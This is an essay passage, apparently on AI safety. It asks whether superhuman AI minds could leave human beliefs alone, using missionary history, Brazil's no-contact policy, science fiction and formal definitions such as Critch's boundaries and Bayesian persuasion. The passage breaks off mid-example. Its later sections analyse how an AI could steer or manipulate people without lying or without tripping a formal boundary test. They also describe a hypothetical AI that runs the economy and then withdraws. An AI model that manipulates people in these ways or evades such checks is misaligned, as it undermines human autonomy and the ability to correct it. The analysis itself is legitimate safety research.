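Jean and John Comaroff, anthropologists who studied British missionaries among the Southern Tswana of South Africa, put more weight on the missions themselves. Their *Of Revelation and Revolution* (1991) describes a "colonization of consciousness". Comaroff's *Christianity and Colonialism in South Africa* separates the missions' ambiguous effect on formal politics from their effect on everyday practices and meanings, through which they spread Western capitalist culture. On this view, a man could reject every sermon and still be changed. For instance, he might learn to divide his day by the mission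 bell and come to see this as how sensible people live.

According to Spinuzzi's (2021) summary of the Comaroffs' book, the Tswana had their own answers to the missionaries, and the encounter changed the British too. Each side came to see its own way of life as a distinct "culture" partly by contrast with the other's.

The Comaroffs' idea is hard to test, because both converts and people who argued against the missionaries in the missionaries' own terms could count as evidence for it. But it describes a gap in rules that cover only what superhuman minds say. An inspector could read every conversation between a family and its AI adviser, find nothing objectionable, and miss that the family had begun to treat every disagreement as a problem for an expert to solve.

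### Did the missions leave people better off?

The most ambitious claim made for the missions is that they helped create democracy. Woodberry's *The Missionary Roots of Liberal Democracy* (2012) reports that the historical presence of Protestant missionaries explains about half the variation in democracy across Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The analysis covers 142 societies and uses more than 50 control variables.

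Woodberry argues that the main causes were side effects of the missionaries' religious aims. Protestants wanted everyone to read the Bible in their own language, so they set up schools and printing presses. Competing groups copied them to keep up, which spread education and printed material to people who never became Protestants. Missionaries who did not depend on the state for money also opposed colonial abuses, particularly when these made it harder to win converts.

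The statistical part of this argument looks fragile. In *Conversionary Protestants Do Not Cause Democracy*, Nikolova and Polansky (2020) repeated the analysis with 26 other measures of democracy, averaged over a longer period, and found no significant relationship between Protestant missions and democracy. They accept that Woodberry's historical research is exhaustive, so missionaries may well have founded schools and opposed abuses in the way he describes. The doubt is about whether this made whole countries more democratic generations later.

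Studies of smaller effects are more convincing, though they have problems too. In *The Long-Term Effects of the Printing Press in sub-Saharan Africa*, Cagé and Rueda (2016) looked only at areas near Protestant missions and tested whether a mission's printing press mattered. People who live closer to the site of a mission press read the news more, trust others more and have more education. The effects are small. Each standard deviation of proximity goes with an increase of 5.3% of a standard deviation in news reading, 8.1% in trust and 6.3% in education. Living near a mission without a press made no significant difference to newspaper reading.

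Cagé and Rueda took the locations of missions from a 1903 atlas. Jedwab and colleagues show that such atlases omit more than 90% of missions in most African countries and favour early, prominent stations in richer places. In Ghana, the estimated effect of missions on economic development was twice as large with atlas data as with the full list of missions, and the smaller estimate was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for why missions had settled where they did. Cagé and Rueda avoid some of this bias by comparing missions with one another. But a press cost about 25 years of a worker's wages, so missionary societies may have put presses in the places with the best prospects. Cagé and Rueda tried to correct for this by matching similar missions, but they concede that they cannot fully separate the effect of printing from other features of a mission.

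The history of the mission presses shows more clearly than the statistics how people could put a mission's tools to their own use. In 1837 Methodist missionaries printed South Africa's first newspaper for black readers, in Xhosa. By 1876 a mission press was printing a Xhosa paper with African editors. One of them, the mission-educated John Tengo Jabavu, began editing *Imvo Zabantsundu*, the country's first black-owned newspaper, in 1884.

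Something similar happened in Canada under much worse conditions. Some historians Feir cites believe that the residential schools produced an educated elite whose members stayed connected to their culture and spent their careers fighting for Indigenous rights. Former students made the schools a public issue and won the settlement that created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. None of this justifies what the schools did, and the children who died could not take part in these efforts.

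### How far does the comparison hold?

History probably makes peaceful contact look worse than it would be. Colonisers brought epidemics, which are one reason some governments now forbid contact with isolated peoples. They also took land and killed people who resisted. A community that has lost many of its elders and most of its territory will struggle to keep its customs whatever anyone preaches to it, and historians cannot easily separate that damage from the effects of persuasion. Canada's government also had a strong interest in making Indigenous peoples disappear, because it wanted their land and resources. Superhuman minds that respected human property would have less reason to want human cultures gone.

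But colonisers worked under limits that would not apply to superhuman minds. Before about 1850, about 60% of European missionaries in Ghana died within three years, mostly from malaria. One mission in South Africa waited almost three years for the type it needed to print in Xhosa. Missionaries had to give much the same sermon to everyone and could not predict how each listener would respond. A superhuman mind might hold a different conversation with every person in a country on the same afternoon, in that person's own dialect.

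These limits gave the weaker side some protection. Because there were so few Europeans, African converts did most of the preaching and could adapt the message. Someone explaining a foreign doctrine to neighbours naturally leaves out what makes no sense to them and adds what seems to be missing. Superhuman minds could explain their ideas themselves, so humans might have less opportunity to rework them. Requiring important ideas from superhuman minds to reach the public through human teachers and translators would restore some of that opportunity, but it would also cause delays and mistakes.

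Distance from home is another difference. Macdonald and Renaud wanted boarding schools because children who went home each evening returned to their parents' culture. An AI companion could surround a child with the AI's culture at home, without anyone having to enforce attendance. But the parents would still be there, and Feir's results suggest that this could matter a lot if the child kept spending time with them.

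Missionaries were also unable to keep some of their implied promises. Comaroff writes that the mission brought a new view of the world but "could not deliver the world to go with it". Converts learned that all souls were equal before God and then lived under white rule. Such disappointment gives people a reason to question what they have adopted and reconsider what they gave up. Superhuman minds might be able to provide the health, wealth and entertainment that came with their way of life, and humans would then have much less reason to turn back.

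## Has a rule of leaving others alone worked, in practice or in fiction?

By the 1980s, some of the Brazilians whose job was to make first contact with isolated Indigenous peoples had decided that nobody should do it. Brazil adopted a policy against such contact in 1987, and India has a similar policy for one island. These are the closest real examples of a powerful society promising to leave a weaker one alone. Fiction writers have applied the same promise to harder cases, including some in which the weaker society will die without help.

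### Brazil's no-contact policy

Sydney Possuelo, who had led many contact expeditions for Funai, Brazil's agency for Indigenous peoples, persuaded the government to make the change. In Scientific American's *Prime Directive for the Last Americans*, he explains that the old policy was meant to share the benefits of civilisation. Instead, influenza and other diseases killed many of the people it reached, and roads, dams and ranches took their land. Even peaceful contact often destroyed a people's culture and self-sufficiency. The Arara, who had attacked crews building the Trans-Amazonian Highway, became poor farmers living on federal aid. Possuelo argued that marking out land and guarding it with armed agents would be more practical than supporting such people indefinitely.

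According to a presentation by Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, an ordinance of 6 July 1987 created a system with separate branches for locating isolated peoples, monitoring them and contacting them. The news outlet Brasil de Fato reports that officials now seek contact only when a group is at risk of extermination. Funai also doesn't run aid projects for isolated groups. The policy restricts outsiders, but isolated people may end their isolation whenever they like.

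*Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026) describes how Funai enforces this rule. Field teams look for traces of isolated groups without approaching them. Other staff watch the forest by satellite, control access at health checkpoints and take part in operations against intruders. Funai can also issue orders restricting the use of land that has no legal boundaries yet.

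In December 2026, Funai had 115 records of isolated groups. The state has confirmed 29 and is still studying the other 86. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a report by the campaign group Survival International, counts at least 196 groups in ten countries, including 124 in Brazil. Logging threatens nearly 65% of the 196, mining more than 40% and drug gangs more than 30%, and missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six. Survival warns that almost half could be wiped out within ten years.

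A study that Oliveira cites found records of isolated groups in 86 areas, only eight of which had no legal protection of any kind. Campaigners quoted by IHU (2023), a Brazilian university institute, may therefore be overstating the problem when they complain that groups without official confirmation get no protection at all. Even confirmed groups can wait a long time. Workers finished marking the boundaries of the Kawahiva people's land in 2026, more than 27 years after the state confirmed that the group existed, and Levi (2026), in *Vitória*, noted that the president still had to sign the final decree. The policy also depends on who is in power. Jair Bolsonaro's government, which left office at the end of 2022, interrupted it for the first time since 1987.

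Researchers can't take a census of people who avoid contact, so they estimate their numbers from satellite images of their gardens. Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023), in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, studied the largest known isolated group, 500 to 1,000 people near the Humaitá river in western Brazil. The area the group clears has grown by about 17% a year since 2015. Human populations don't grow that fast, and the researchers suspect that steel tools explain part of the increase. Even so, they see tentative support for leaving such groups alone. They are more worried about smaller groups, including one village just across the border in Peru that has not been visible in the images for five years.

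The steel tools show that this isolation is incomplete. Neighbouring Indigenous communities leave machetes and axes for isolated groups, and even plant gardens for them, hoping to prevent raids. Even the people for whom the policy has worked best, who refuse to meet outsiders, probably use outsiders' tools.

In November 2026 some isolated Awá-Guajá walked out of the forest in Maranhão state, accepted food at a Guajajara village and went back. The Brazilian Report's *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (2026) says this had not happened for decades. Jornal de Brasília's *Indígenas isolados entram em contato com moradores no Maranhão e geram preocupação* (2026) put the group at about 20 people and reported alarm at how thin the children and elders were. Imirante's *Aproximação de indígenas isolados mobiliza equipes de saúde no Maranhão; entenda* (2026) put it at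 15 and said that ten health workers were monitoring the area. A researcher in Oropeza's BBC report *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (2026) called the visit an alarming sign of deforestation.

Nobody had forced contact on these people, so the policy held in a narrow sense. But they had little choice about coming out if loggers had left them hungry.

### The sea around North Sentinel Island

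The Sentinelese live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal. Under a 1956 regulation, India bars outsiders from landing there without permission or coming within several kilometres of the island, and its police and coast guard patrol the area. Officials used to bring coconuts and other gifts, but they stopped visiting regularly in the 1990s.

The North Sentinel Islanders do much of the enforcement themselves. In 2006 they killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore. In 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had come illegally to convert them. Sapiens' *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone* recounts that the police left Chau's body on the beach. In 2025 Indian police arrested another American who had landed there and left a can of cola as a gift.

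The policy seems to have worked, in that the Sentinelese are still there and still refuse visitors, though nobody knows how many there are. But their island has an obvious boundary and little that outsiders want. India has been less careful with the Shompen of Great Nicobar, another mostly uncontacted people. The government plans a huge industrial port and other developments on their island, which Survival warns could wipe them out.

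### Would planned contact save lives?

In June 2015 the journal *Science* published an editorial by two American anthropologists, Robert Walker and Kim Hill, who argued that isolated peoples could not stay isolated and that governments should plan for contact. According to Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, they thought it unethical to leave them alone, because loggers, miners and drug smugglers would reach them anyway. They argued that a prepared team with doctors, interpreters and plenty of food should get there first and stay for at least a year.

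Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) gave the fullest version of the case in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* They tracked the gardens of eight isolated groups by satellite for 10 to 14 years and found only one that was large and growing, the same Humaitá group that later did so well. They estimated that each of the others had fewer than 120 people. They advised leaving growing groups alone and contacting the rest only if the government could organise it well. If it couldn't, they advised it to improve those groups' protection and prepare a better plan.

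The two sides also disagree about how deadly contact is. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. On average, an epidemic killed 25% of the group within a year, with a range from under 1% to 97%. The death rate fell over time, and the paper's model predicts 10% for a contact made in 2015. The epidemics recorded since 2000 all killed less than 5%, but there were only four, and two were hepatitis, which is seldom deadly.

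Survival says that disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. This is closer to the 25% figure than it looks, because 25% is the toll of a single epidemic. Groups with several epidemics on record had one about every seven years. Six average epidemics would kill 82% of a group if no children were born in between, but later epidemics tended to be milder and survivors had children. The records also leave out any group that disease wiped out before an outsider could write about it. But Walker, Kesler and Hill note that Brazil's Indigenous peoples had on average already shrunk to less than a fifth of their earlier numbers by the time lasting peaceful contact began, so isolation had not kept them safe from violence and infection.

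What happened after particular contacts depended heavily on medical care and on how long it lasted.

| People contacted | Care provided | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ache, Paraguay, 1978 | Antibiotic injections, and food for the sick | 1 of 25 |
| Puerto Barra Ache, Paraguay, 1979 | A missionary family who stayed for good | 0 of 35 |
| Another Ache community, 1975 | A year of care, until the missionaries took a holiday | "Many" |
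| Yora, Peru | Up to six months of care, until the missionaries went on leave | Dozens within a few weeks |
| Arara, Brazil | Doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter | An unstated number |

The first four cases come from Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, and Hill was present soon after some of these contacts. Stephen Corry, then Survival's director, cites the Arara case for the other side in Truthout's *Uncontacted Tribes Don’t Need the “Protection” of Western Anthropologists*. Possuelo had prepared that expedition so thoroughly that he expected nobody to die, but people died. The Independent's *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns* quotes a similar warning about two Awá women who nearly died of tuberculosis despite the best available care.

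Other critics objected to the idea itself. *Isolated tribes* (Feather, 2015), a letter to *Science*, argued that isolated peoples should decide if, when and how contact happens. Feather also feared that oil companies and loggers would take over any programme of planned contact. Peru had already opened about a third of the area it had set aside for the Yora to gas extraction, despite an official policy of leaving people alone. Funai responded in 2016 with an open letter that 18 experts signed, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Brazilian government rejects calls for forced contact with isolated Amazonian tribes* (2016). Indigenous organisations from across South America called the proposal dangerous and illegal in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*.

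The critics have the stronger practical argument. Contact seems fairly safe when skilled people stay for years, but governments that can't keep loggers out of a reserve are unlikely to pay for decades of medical care. The 2023 satellite study, with Walker again as first author, is also much more favorable to leaving large, growing groups alone. The case for planned contact is stronger for a tiny group with miners nearby, and Brazil's policy already allows contact in such cases.

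Neither side can settle what isolated people would want if they knew more. Walker, Kesler and Hill report that the people they interviewed after contact all gave similar accounts of staying hidden mainly because they feared slaughter and slavery, though they wanted steel tools and new ideas. Corry replies that no tribe would give up isolation if it could first see the poverty and suicides on some reservations, and quotes an Awá man who would tell his uncontacted relatives that there is nothing for them outside. Isolated people can't compare the two lives without learning about the outside world, which is already a form of contact. The interviews don't avoid this problem, because contact had changed the people who gave them.

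Superhuman minds would not carry measles, so the strongest reason for Brazil's policy would not apply to them. They might also provide better care than the missionaries did, because they would not need time off. Possuelo's other reason, that even peaceful contact breaks a people's culture and self-sufficiency, would still apply, but it is more disputed. In *No Contact*, Malik (2011) accepts the medical case but complains that Funai's policy treats modern life itself as a disease. Malik calls the policy a real-life version of the Prime Directive, the best-known rule of non-interference in fiction.

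### When leaving people alone means letting them die

In the television series *Star Trek*, the Prime Directive forbids officers of Starfleet, an exploration and defence service, from interfering in the natural development of other societies. It is strictest for peoples who cannot yet travel faster than light, most of whom don't know that anyone is watching. The usual defence is that well-meant interference has too often ended in disaster. Three episodes are about whether the rule still makes sense when a whole people is about to die.

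In "Pen Pals" (1989), the android officer Data answers a radio message from a girl whose planet is being torn apart by earthquakes. The ship's officers argue over whether to help. Captain Picard asks whether they would also step in if the cause were an epidemic, a war or an oppressive government, and nobody can say where to stop. Picard orders Data to break off contact, then hears the frightened girl's voice and changes his mind. The crew stabilize the planet from orbit without its people knowing, and the ship's doctor erases the girl's memory of Data.

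Picard's question has a better answer than the officers find. Stopping an earthquake doesn't impose beliefs or a way of life on anyone, whereas removing a government does. A superhuman mind could likewise deflect an asteroid without changing human opinions much. The ending is more troubling, because the crew erase some of a child's memories to keep her culture untouched. A rule that protects only societies would permit this, so individuals would need protection too.

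"Homeward" (1994) applies the rule more harshly. A planet is losing its atmosphere, and Picard's crew watch it die because the Prime Directive forbids a rescue. A human observer, Nikolai Rozhenko, has secretly moved one village onto the ship, into a simulation of its landscape, so that the villagers can travel to a new planet without knowing they have left home. The village's chronicler wanders out and learns the truth. He can neither tell the others nor live with the secret, and he kills himself.

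It is hard to see what the rule protects here, since its purpose is to let a people develop in its own way, and a dead people can't develop. Brazil's policy is more sensible because it permits contact when a group faces extermination. But the chronicler's death shows the danger of hidden help. Rozhenko saved the villagers by deceiving them about where they were, and he had to keep deceiving them for as long as he helped them.

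In "Dear Doctor" (2002), set before the Prime Directive exists, the Valakians are dying of a genetic disease. They know about other worlds and ask for help. The ship's doctor, Phlox, finds a cure but believes that evolution is favouring the Menk, a less advanced people who live on the same planet under Valakian control. Captain Archer gives the Valakians medicine for their symptoms and withholds the cure.

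This is the weakest of the three cases for non-interference. Evolution has no plan that a cure could spoil, and a forecast about what the Menk may become in centuries is a poor reason to let living patients die. Withholding the cure also favours one people over another, so it isn't a neutral decision. A superhuman mind that could predict human history far better than Phlox might be tempted by the same reasoning, and it would be just as wrong to ignore the people asking for help.

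### Observers and benevolent rulers

*Hard to Be a God* (1964), a novel by the Soviet writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, follows a historian from a peaceful future Earth who lives undercover as a nobleman, Don Rumata, on a planet still in its Middle Ages. Rumata may observe and may quietly help a few scholars escape, but he must not kill anyone or redirect history. When the authorities begin murdering everyone who can read, Rumata asks a learned doctor what he would request from a god. Each gift the doctor suggests would fail. The strong would seize any food a god provided, for instance. The doctor finally asks that the god leave people to go their own way, and Rumata answers that he couldn't bear to. Later, soldiers kill the woman Rumata loves, and he kills his way through the city with a sword.

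The rule fails because Rumata has friends among the people he observes. He can stay neutral towards a population but not towards people he dines with every week. A superhuman mind might not lose its temper, but if engineers gave it real concern for the humans it served, strict neutrality would conflict with that concern every day. The doctor's answers also make it harder to say that Rumata should simply have done more.

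In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), stronger aliens called the Overlords rule humans openly and well. They end war and poverty and forbid cruelty to animals, though they also keep humans from travelling to the stars and hide their real purpose. They lend historians a machine that shows any scene from the past five thousand years. Most people lose their faith within days of seeing how their religions began, without the Overlords arguing with anyone. Science and art fade in the comfort that follows, and some people eventually start an island colony to keep human creativity alive.

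The machine does to nearly all of humanity what the honest adviser did to the woman who left her church. Calling this manipulation would be strange, since historians today would very much like to have such a machine. The decline of art and science is a different kind of loss, because no particular act causes it. People stop striving when someone more capable has already solved most of their problems.

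In Iain M. Banks's novels and stories, the Culture is a rich and peaceful civilisation run largely by superhuman AIs called Minds. It routinely interferes in less advanced societies and claims its record shows that, on average, this leaves people better off. In *The State of the Art* (1989), its agents visit Earth in the 1970s and decide to leave it alone, partly to keep an untouched world to compare with those the Culture has interfered in. In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture's attempt to undermine a caste system sets off a civil war that kills billions.

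A record of good results is a better reason to intervene than good intentions, and missionaries never had that kind of evidence. But the Culture keeps the record itself and decides what counts as better off. Good results on average also do little for people in a society where the intervention went wrong. The people of Earth never agreed to be left alone as a comparison, and if the Culture's help is as good as it says, some of them die for lack of it.

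The Minds do observe one limit on themselves. They could read the thoughts of humans and other biological creatures, but they consider it shameful to do so without permission. In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the *Grey Area* searches an old officer's memories for evidence of genocide and punishes him with dreams of what the victims suffered. Other ships shun it and give it an obscene nickname. The taboo works without police because each Mind cares what the others think, but it doesn't stop the *Grey Area*, and the officer has no say in how the other Minds treat the ship.

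Ted Chiang's very short story "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000) is written as a scientific journal article. Enhanced people called metahumans do all the important research and share it through a technology that ordinary humans can't use. Human scientists spend their careers interpreting what metahumans publish and taking apart what they make. The metahumans neither rule the humans nor try to change their opinions. The narrator insists that humans are in no danger of being absorbed, unlike weaker cultures in the past, and urges readers to keep working.

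Chiang's story comes closest of these to peaceful coexistence that follows every rule. It shows that people could keep their beliefs, languages and institutions and still lose their place in a shared project. Non-interference would not prevent this, and might make it worse if it discouraged metahumans from explaining their work. Chiang leaves open how serious the loss is. Most people today can't produce the science they rely on either, but they could talk to someone who can.

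### What the stories leave out

These stories don't show how often non-interference would succeed, because their writers choose the outcomes. Banks can make the Minds' statistics correct by saying they are, and Clarke can decide that comfort kills art. Stories also need conflict. An episode in which the crew obey the Prime Directive and the planet does fine without them would be dull, so the rule probably looks worse on screen than it would be in practice. Stories can still reveal cases that the people who made a rule forgot, such as the child whose memory the crew erase.

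The policies and most of the stories also assume that the weaker side lives apart from the stronger or doesn't know about it. The Sentinelese know that outsiders exist but feed themselves, and the villagers in "Homeward" don't know about the outsiders at all. Humans living beside superhuman minds would know about them and would probably rely on them for medicine, science and much of the economy. Chiang's humans are the closest match, but even they can do their work without asking the metahumans anything.

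For people in that position, withdrawal could be the most dangerous policy. The Yora had come to need help that only their carers could give, and dozens of them died after the carers left. Staying but keeping silent would not be neutral either, since a superhuman doctor who refused to advise a patient would still influence the patient's decision.

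## Can non-interference be defined precisely?

Brazil's officials can tell whether someone has crossed the edge of a reserve, but people living beside superhuman minds would have no such boundary, so they would need a rule about influence itself. Epistemic non-interference is the rule that superhuman minds must leave humans to form their beliefs and values by their own processes. This rule is hard to apply because it is unclear whether a doctor's warning or a well-chosen statistic would break it.

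Existing research offers three precise definitions of non-interference. The strictest forbids any effect that humans could observe, a looser one forbids only effects that bypass the senses, and the loosest forbids only false statements.

### No visible effect at all

The strictest definition comes from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wanted a way to prove that a shared computer kept its users' secrets. *Security Policies and Security Models* proposed a condition called noninterference, which requires that the actions of one group of users never change what another group sees.

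The test works by deletion. Take any sequence of commands that the users might give, and note what a protected user sees at the end. Then delete every command that came from the other group, run the remaining commands from the same starting point, and look again. Write w for the full sequence, p(w) for the sequence after the deletions, and out(u, w) for what user u sees after w. The condition is then

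out(u, w) = out(u, p(w))

for every possible sequence w and every protected user u. One sequence that gives a different result is enough to break it. Suppose a general may create a secret file and a clerk must not learn of it. However often the general edits the file, the computer has to tell the clerk that no such file exists.

The condition applies in only one direction. The general may read everything the clerk writes, and Goguen and Meseguer call such users invisible because they can see without being seen. If superhuman minds were the invisible users and humans the protected ones, the result would resemble the strictest form of the Prime Directive.

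Any useful contact breaks this rule. If a woman asks a superhuman mind whether two medicines are safe together, she sees an answer she would not have seen if the mind had done nothing. The answer breaks the rule even if it is true and she wanted it. Silent help breaks the rule too. The people in "Pen Pals" never learn that anyone helped them, but they notice that the ground has stopped shaking.

An agent that nothing can influence cannot learn or cooperate. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) illustrates this with a jam session. The violinist's "plasticity" is how much she listens and responds to the piano and guitar. Noninterference would reduce it to zero, and she would play as if she were alone.

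### Letting some things through

Most organisations need some communication, so Goguen and Meseguer allowed a policy to name permitted channels. Two groups may then affect each other through certain commands, but everything else they do must still pass the deletion test. Permission can also depend on what has already happened. For example, a user might be allowed to give a command only after someone with authority grants permission, and only until that person revokes it. A similar rule could let a superhuman mind advise a person only after she asks, and require it to stop when she tells it to.

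Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes two systems that need such channels. One encrypts messages before sending them over a network. The text must pass through the encryption device, while the address, which has to stay readable, takes a separate bypass. The policy allows no other route. The other system holds military secrets, and information can move from the top-secret level to a lower one only through a trusted component called the Downgrader.

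A rule that important ideas from superhuman minds must reach the public through human teachers would have the same structure. The minds could influence the teachers, and the teachers could influence the public, but the minds could not influence the public directly.

Even for computers, this was hard to define correctly. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's original treatment of channels was wrong, as they recognised in their next paper. Haigh and Young later saw that the test must account for what happens after each action. In the classroom case, an action by the mind is allowed to change what a pupil sees only if the teacher acts in between. Rushby then argued that one of Haigh and Young's main theorems was also incorrect, and used a computer to check a replacement. This work took ten years, even though the researchers could write down every state and command of the machines they studied.

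The bigger problem is that a list of channels does not restrict what passes through them. Rushby notes that specifying what the encryption device and the bypass must do is a separate problem. A broken device that sent every message unencrypted would still satisfy the channel policy, and so would a teacher who read aloud whatever the superhuman mind had written.

A policy could instead limit how much information gets through. Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. But the importance of a message has little to do with its length. A patient who asks whether a lump is cancer may need only one bit, and a false answer is as short as a true one.

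### Critch's boundaries

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch looked for a definition that would allow ordinary contact but still protect what is inside a person. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) starts from things like cell membranes, garden fences and national borders, which separate the inside of a living system from the outside. Its definition divides the world into four parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example: a woman reading a message from an AI |
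|---|---|---|
| E | Environment: everything outside | The AI, its plans and the screen |
| P | Perceptions: the part of the boundary that the environment mainly controls | The light reaching her eyes |
| A | Actions: the part of the boundary that the interior mainly controls | What she says and does |
| V | Interior, which Critch calls the "viscera" | Her memories, beliefs and feelings |

Influence should come in through P and go out through A. Critch uses the word "infiltration" for influence that reaches the inside without going through P. At each moment t, its size is

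I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. The small letters mark the time, and the vertical bar means "given that one already knows". The formula measures how much better an observer who knows everything about the woman's interior, actions and perceptions at this moment could predict her interior and actions a moment later by also learning the state of the world outside her. Adding this up over every moment gives the total infiltration, though Critch would also accept an average or the largest value. A matching measure, exfiltration, covers information that leaks out of her without passing through her actions.

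Suppose a superhuman mind tosses a fair coin to decide whether a woman will support or oppose a new dam. First, it uses a device that rewrites her neurons directly. Because nothing she perceives reveals how the coin fell, an observer could only guess her new opinion before learning the result but can predict it afterward, so the infiltration under the formula is one bit.

Now suppose the mind sends her one of two messages instead. One exploits her fear of floods and the other her grief for the valley where she grew up, and the mind knows that either will work. Her opinion depends on the coin as completely as before. But the observer already knows P, which includes the words that reached her eyes, and can predict her opinion from them. Learning how the coin fell doesn't improve the prediction, so the infiltration is zero.

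The formula therefore detects break-ins but not manipulation. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an online explanation of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration. Vladimir Nesov objected in the comments that it doesn't help much to know that you can be hijacked only through the expected entrance.

A reader of a related post, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, gave a biological version of the problem. Viruses generally enter a cell because the cell lets them in, not by piercing its membrane. The cell also lets in nutrients, and the reader could not see how to distinguish the two without referring to the cell's preferences. Manipulative and helpful messages pose the same difficulty, since people take in both by reading them.

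David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as Davidad and hopes to base AI safety rules on boundaries, accepted much of this in the same discussion. He thought ordinary speech does not break a person's boundary, and that offering someone a bad deal they will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen does not break it either. Showing them the advertisement might, if its effect on people was unlike anything they normally encounter, but familiar advertising tricks would not. Dalrymple called this a weak point of the concept and wanted extra protection against superhuman persuasion. One of his suggestions was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all, with human-level AIs blocking any action that carried a meaningful message. That would work, but it gives up nearly as much as strict noninterference does.

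### Respecting a person's own way of deciding

Critch adds a condition that might work better, based on an organism's decision rule. This rule describes how the organism's next interior state and actions follow from its present interior, actions and perceptions. Respecting the organism means letting its own rule keep operating. The rule fits well if it keeps predicting what the organism does, and it cannot fit perfectly if there is any infiltration.

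Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex opens its boundary in a way that lets Bailey's own decision rule determine whether Bailey opens too. If Bailey does, material crosses the boundary without violating it. This is close to consent, and it also explains how a surgeon can cut into a patient without wronging them.

It helps less with the woman and the dam. Her decision rule describes how she decides, even if she decides badly, and Critch points out that a good fit means only that the rule predicts her well. If fear of floods reliably overrides her judgement, her response to a message that exploits the fear follows her rule.

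Her interior includes her memories, so a rule that allows for ordinary learning has to let new experiences change how she responds later. A rule that broad would describe her conversion to a cult she can no longer question as well as it describes what she learned in a statistics course, so it gives no basis for saying that the cult's messages changed the rule itself. Narrowing the rule enough to exclude the conversion would probably exclude a good deal of education too.

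In a later post, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch writes that for humans to keep the ability to correct an AI, it must not mess with their perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that diminishes their autonomy. This condition covers manipulative messages because it includes perceptions. But applying it requires knowing when a message diminishes someone's autonomy, which the infiltration formula does not measure.

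A commenter on the post about membranes suspected that every precise definition would either leave easy ways to hurt someone without crossing the boundary or protect the person's entire state. If it protected the entire state, people would cross one another's boundaries constantly, and only some notion of implied consent could separate the acceptable crossings from the rest. Another reader replied, correctly, that nobody had proved this, but the dilemma describes Critch's definition fairly well. In an example from a comment on the compilation, an AI could harm people without crossing a boundary by running the whole economy until they had forgotten how to, and then stopping. Its withdrawal would kill people, as the missionaries' departure from the Yora did.

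Infiltration is still worth forbidding. A ban would cover brain implants that rewrite beliefs, and inspectors could apply it without knowing what anyone prefers. Critch speculates that very different kinds of minds could agree to respect boundaries because they can define boundaries without referring to preferences, using general ideas such as information and causation.

### Boundaries that move

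Critch's boundary is an approximate version of a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Anyone who knows the values of those variables learns nothing more about one side by studying the other. Demski (2023) argued in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that such a blanket cannot follow anything that moves unpredictably, and credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

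*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may jump left or right depending on what it senses, in a model of the world made up of small regions of space at particular times. A Markov blanket drawn around both landing places contains empty air, and one that leaves them out misses the grasshopper after it jumps. Waiting to see where the grasshopper lands doesn't help, because the model determines its Markov blankets before anything is observed.

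John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that the blanket need not consist of fixed places. Its variables could be things like the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is. Demski then added a note to the post conceding that the argument had made an unnecessary assumption. He still worried that variables defined so freely might lose the connection to cause and effect that Critch needs to separate what comes in from what goes out. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) considers movement solvable by tracking features that stay the same as the agent moves. It also argues that real boundaries must leak for an agent to learn or communicate, and proposes tolerating a small amount of leakage.

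The grasshopper is probably not a serious obstacle, then. For humans, the harder question is how far the boundary extends. A man might keep his diary, his plans and most of his memories of other people in an AI assistant. If the assistant is part of his interior, a company that alters it overnight has infiltrated his mind. If it is part of his environment, the alteration reaches him only through a screen, and the infiltration is zero. Someone has to choose the boundary before infiltration can be calculated, and the formula provides no way to make that choice.

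### A ban on falsehood

The simplest rule would require superhuman minds to say only true things, but this would not stop them from steering people. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proved that a speaker can steer a perfectly rational listener without lying or hiding anything. An accuracy rule still has value, as the experiments with conspiracy theories showed.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. By law, the prosecutor must then report the full result truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation worked.

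With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Such an investigation might establish only whether the defendant was near the scene that evening. The results for 100 defendants would be as follows.

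| | Result incriminates | Result clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |

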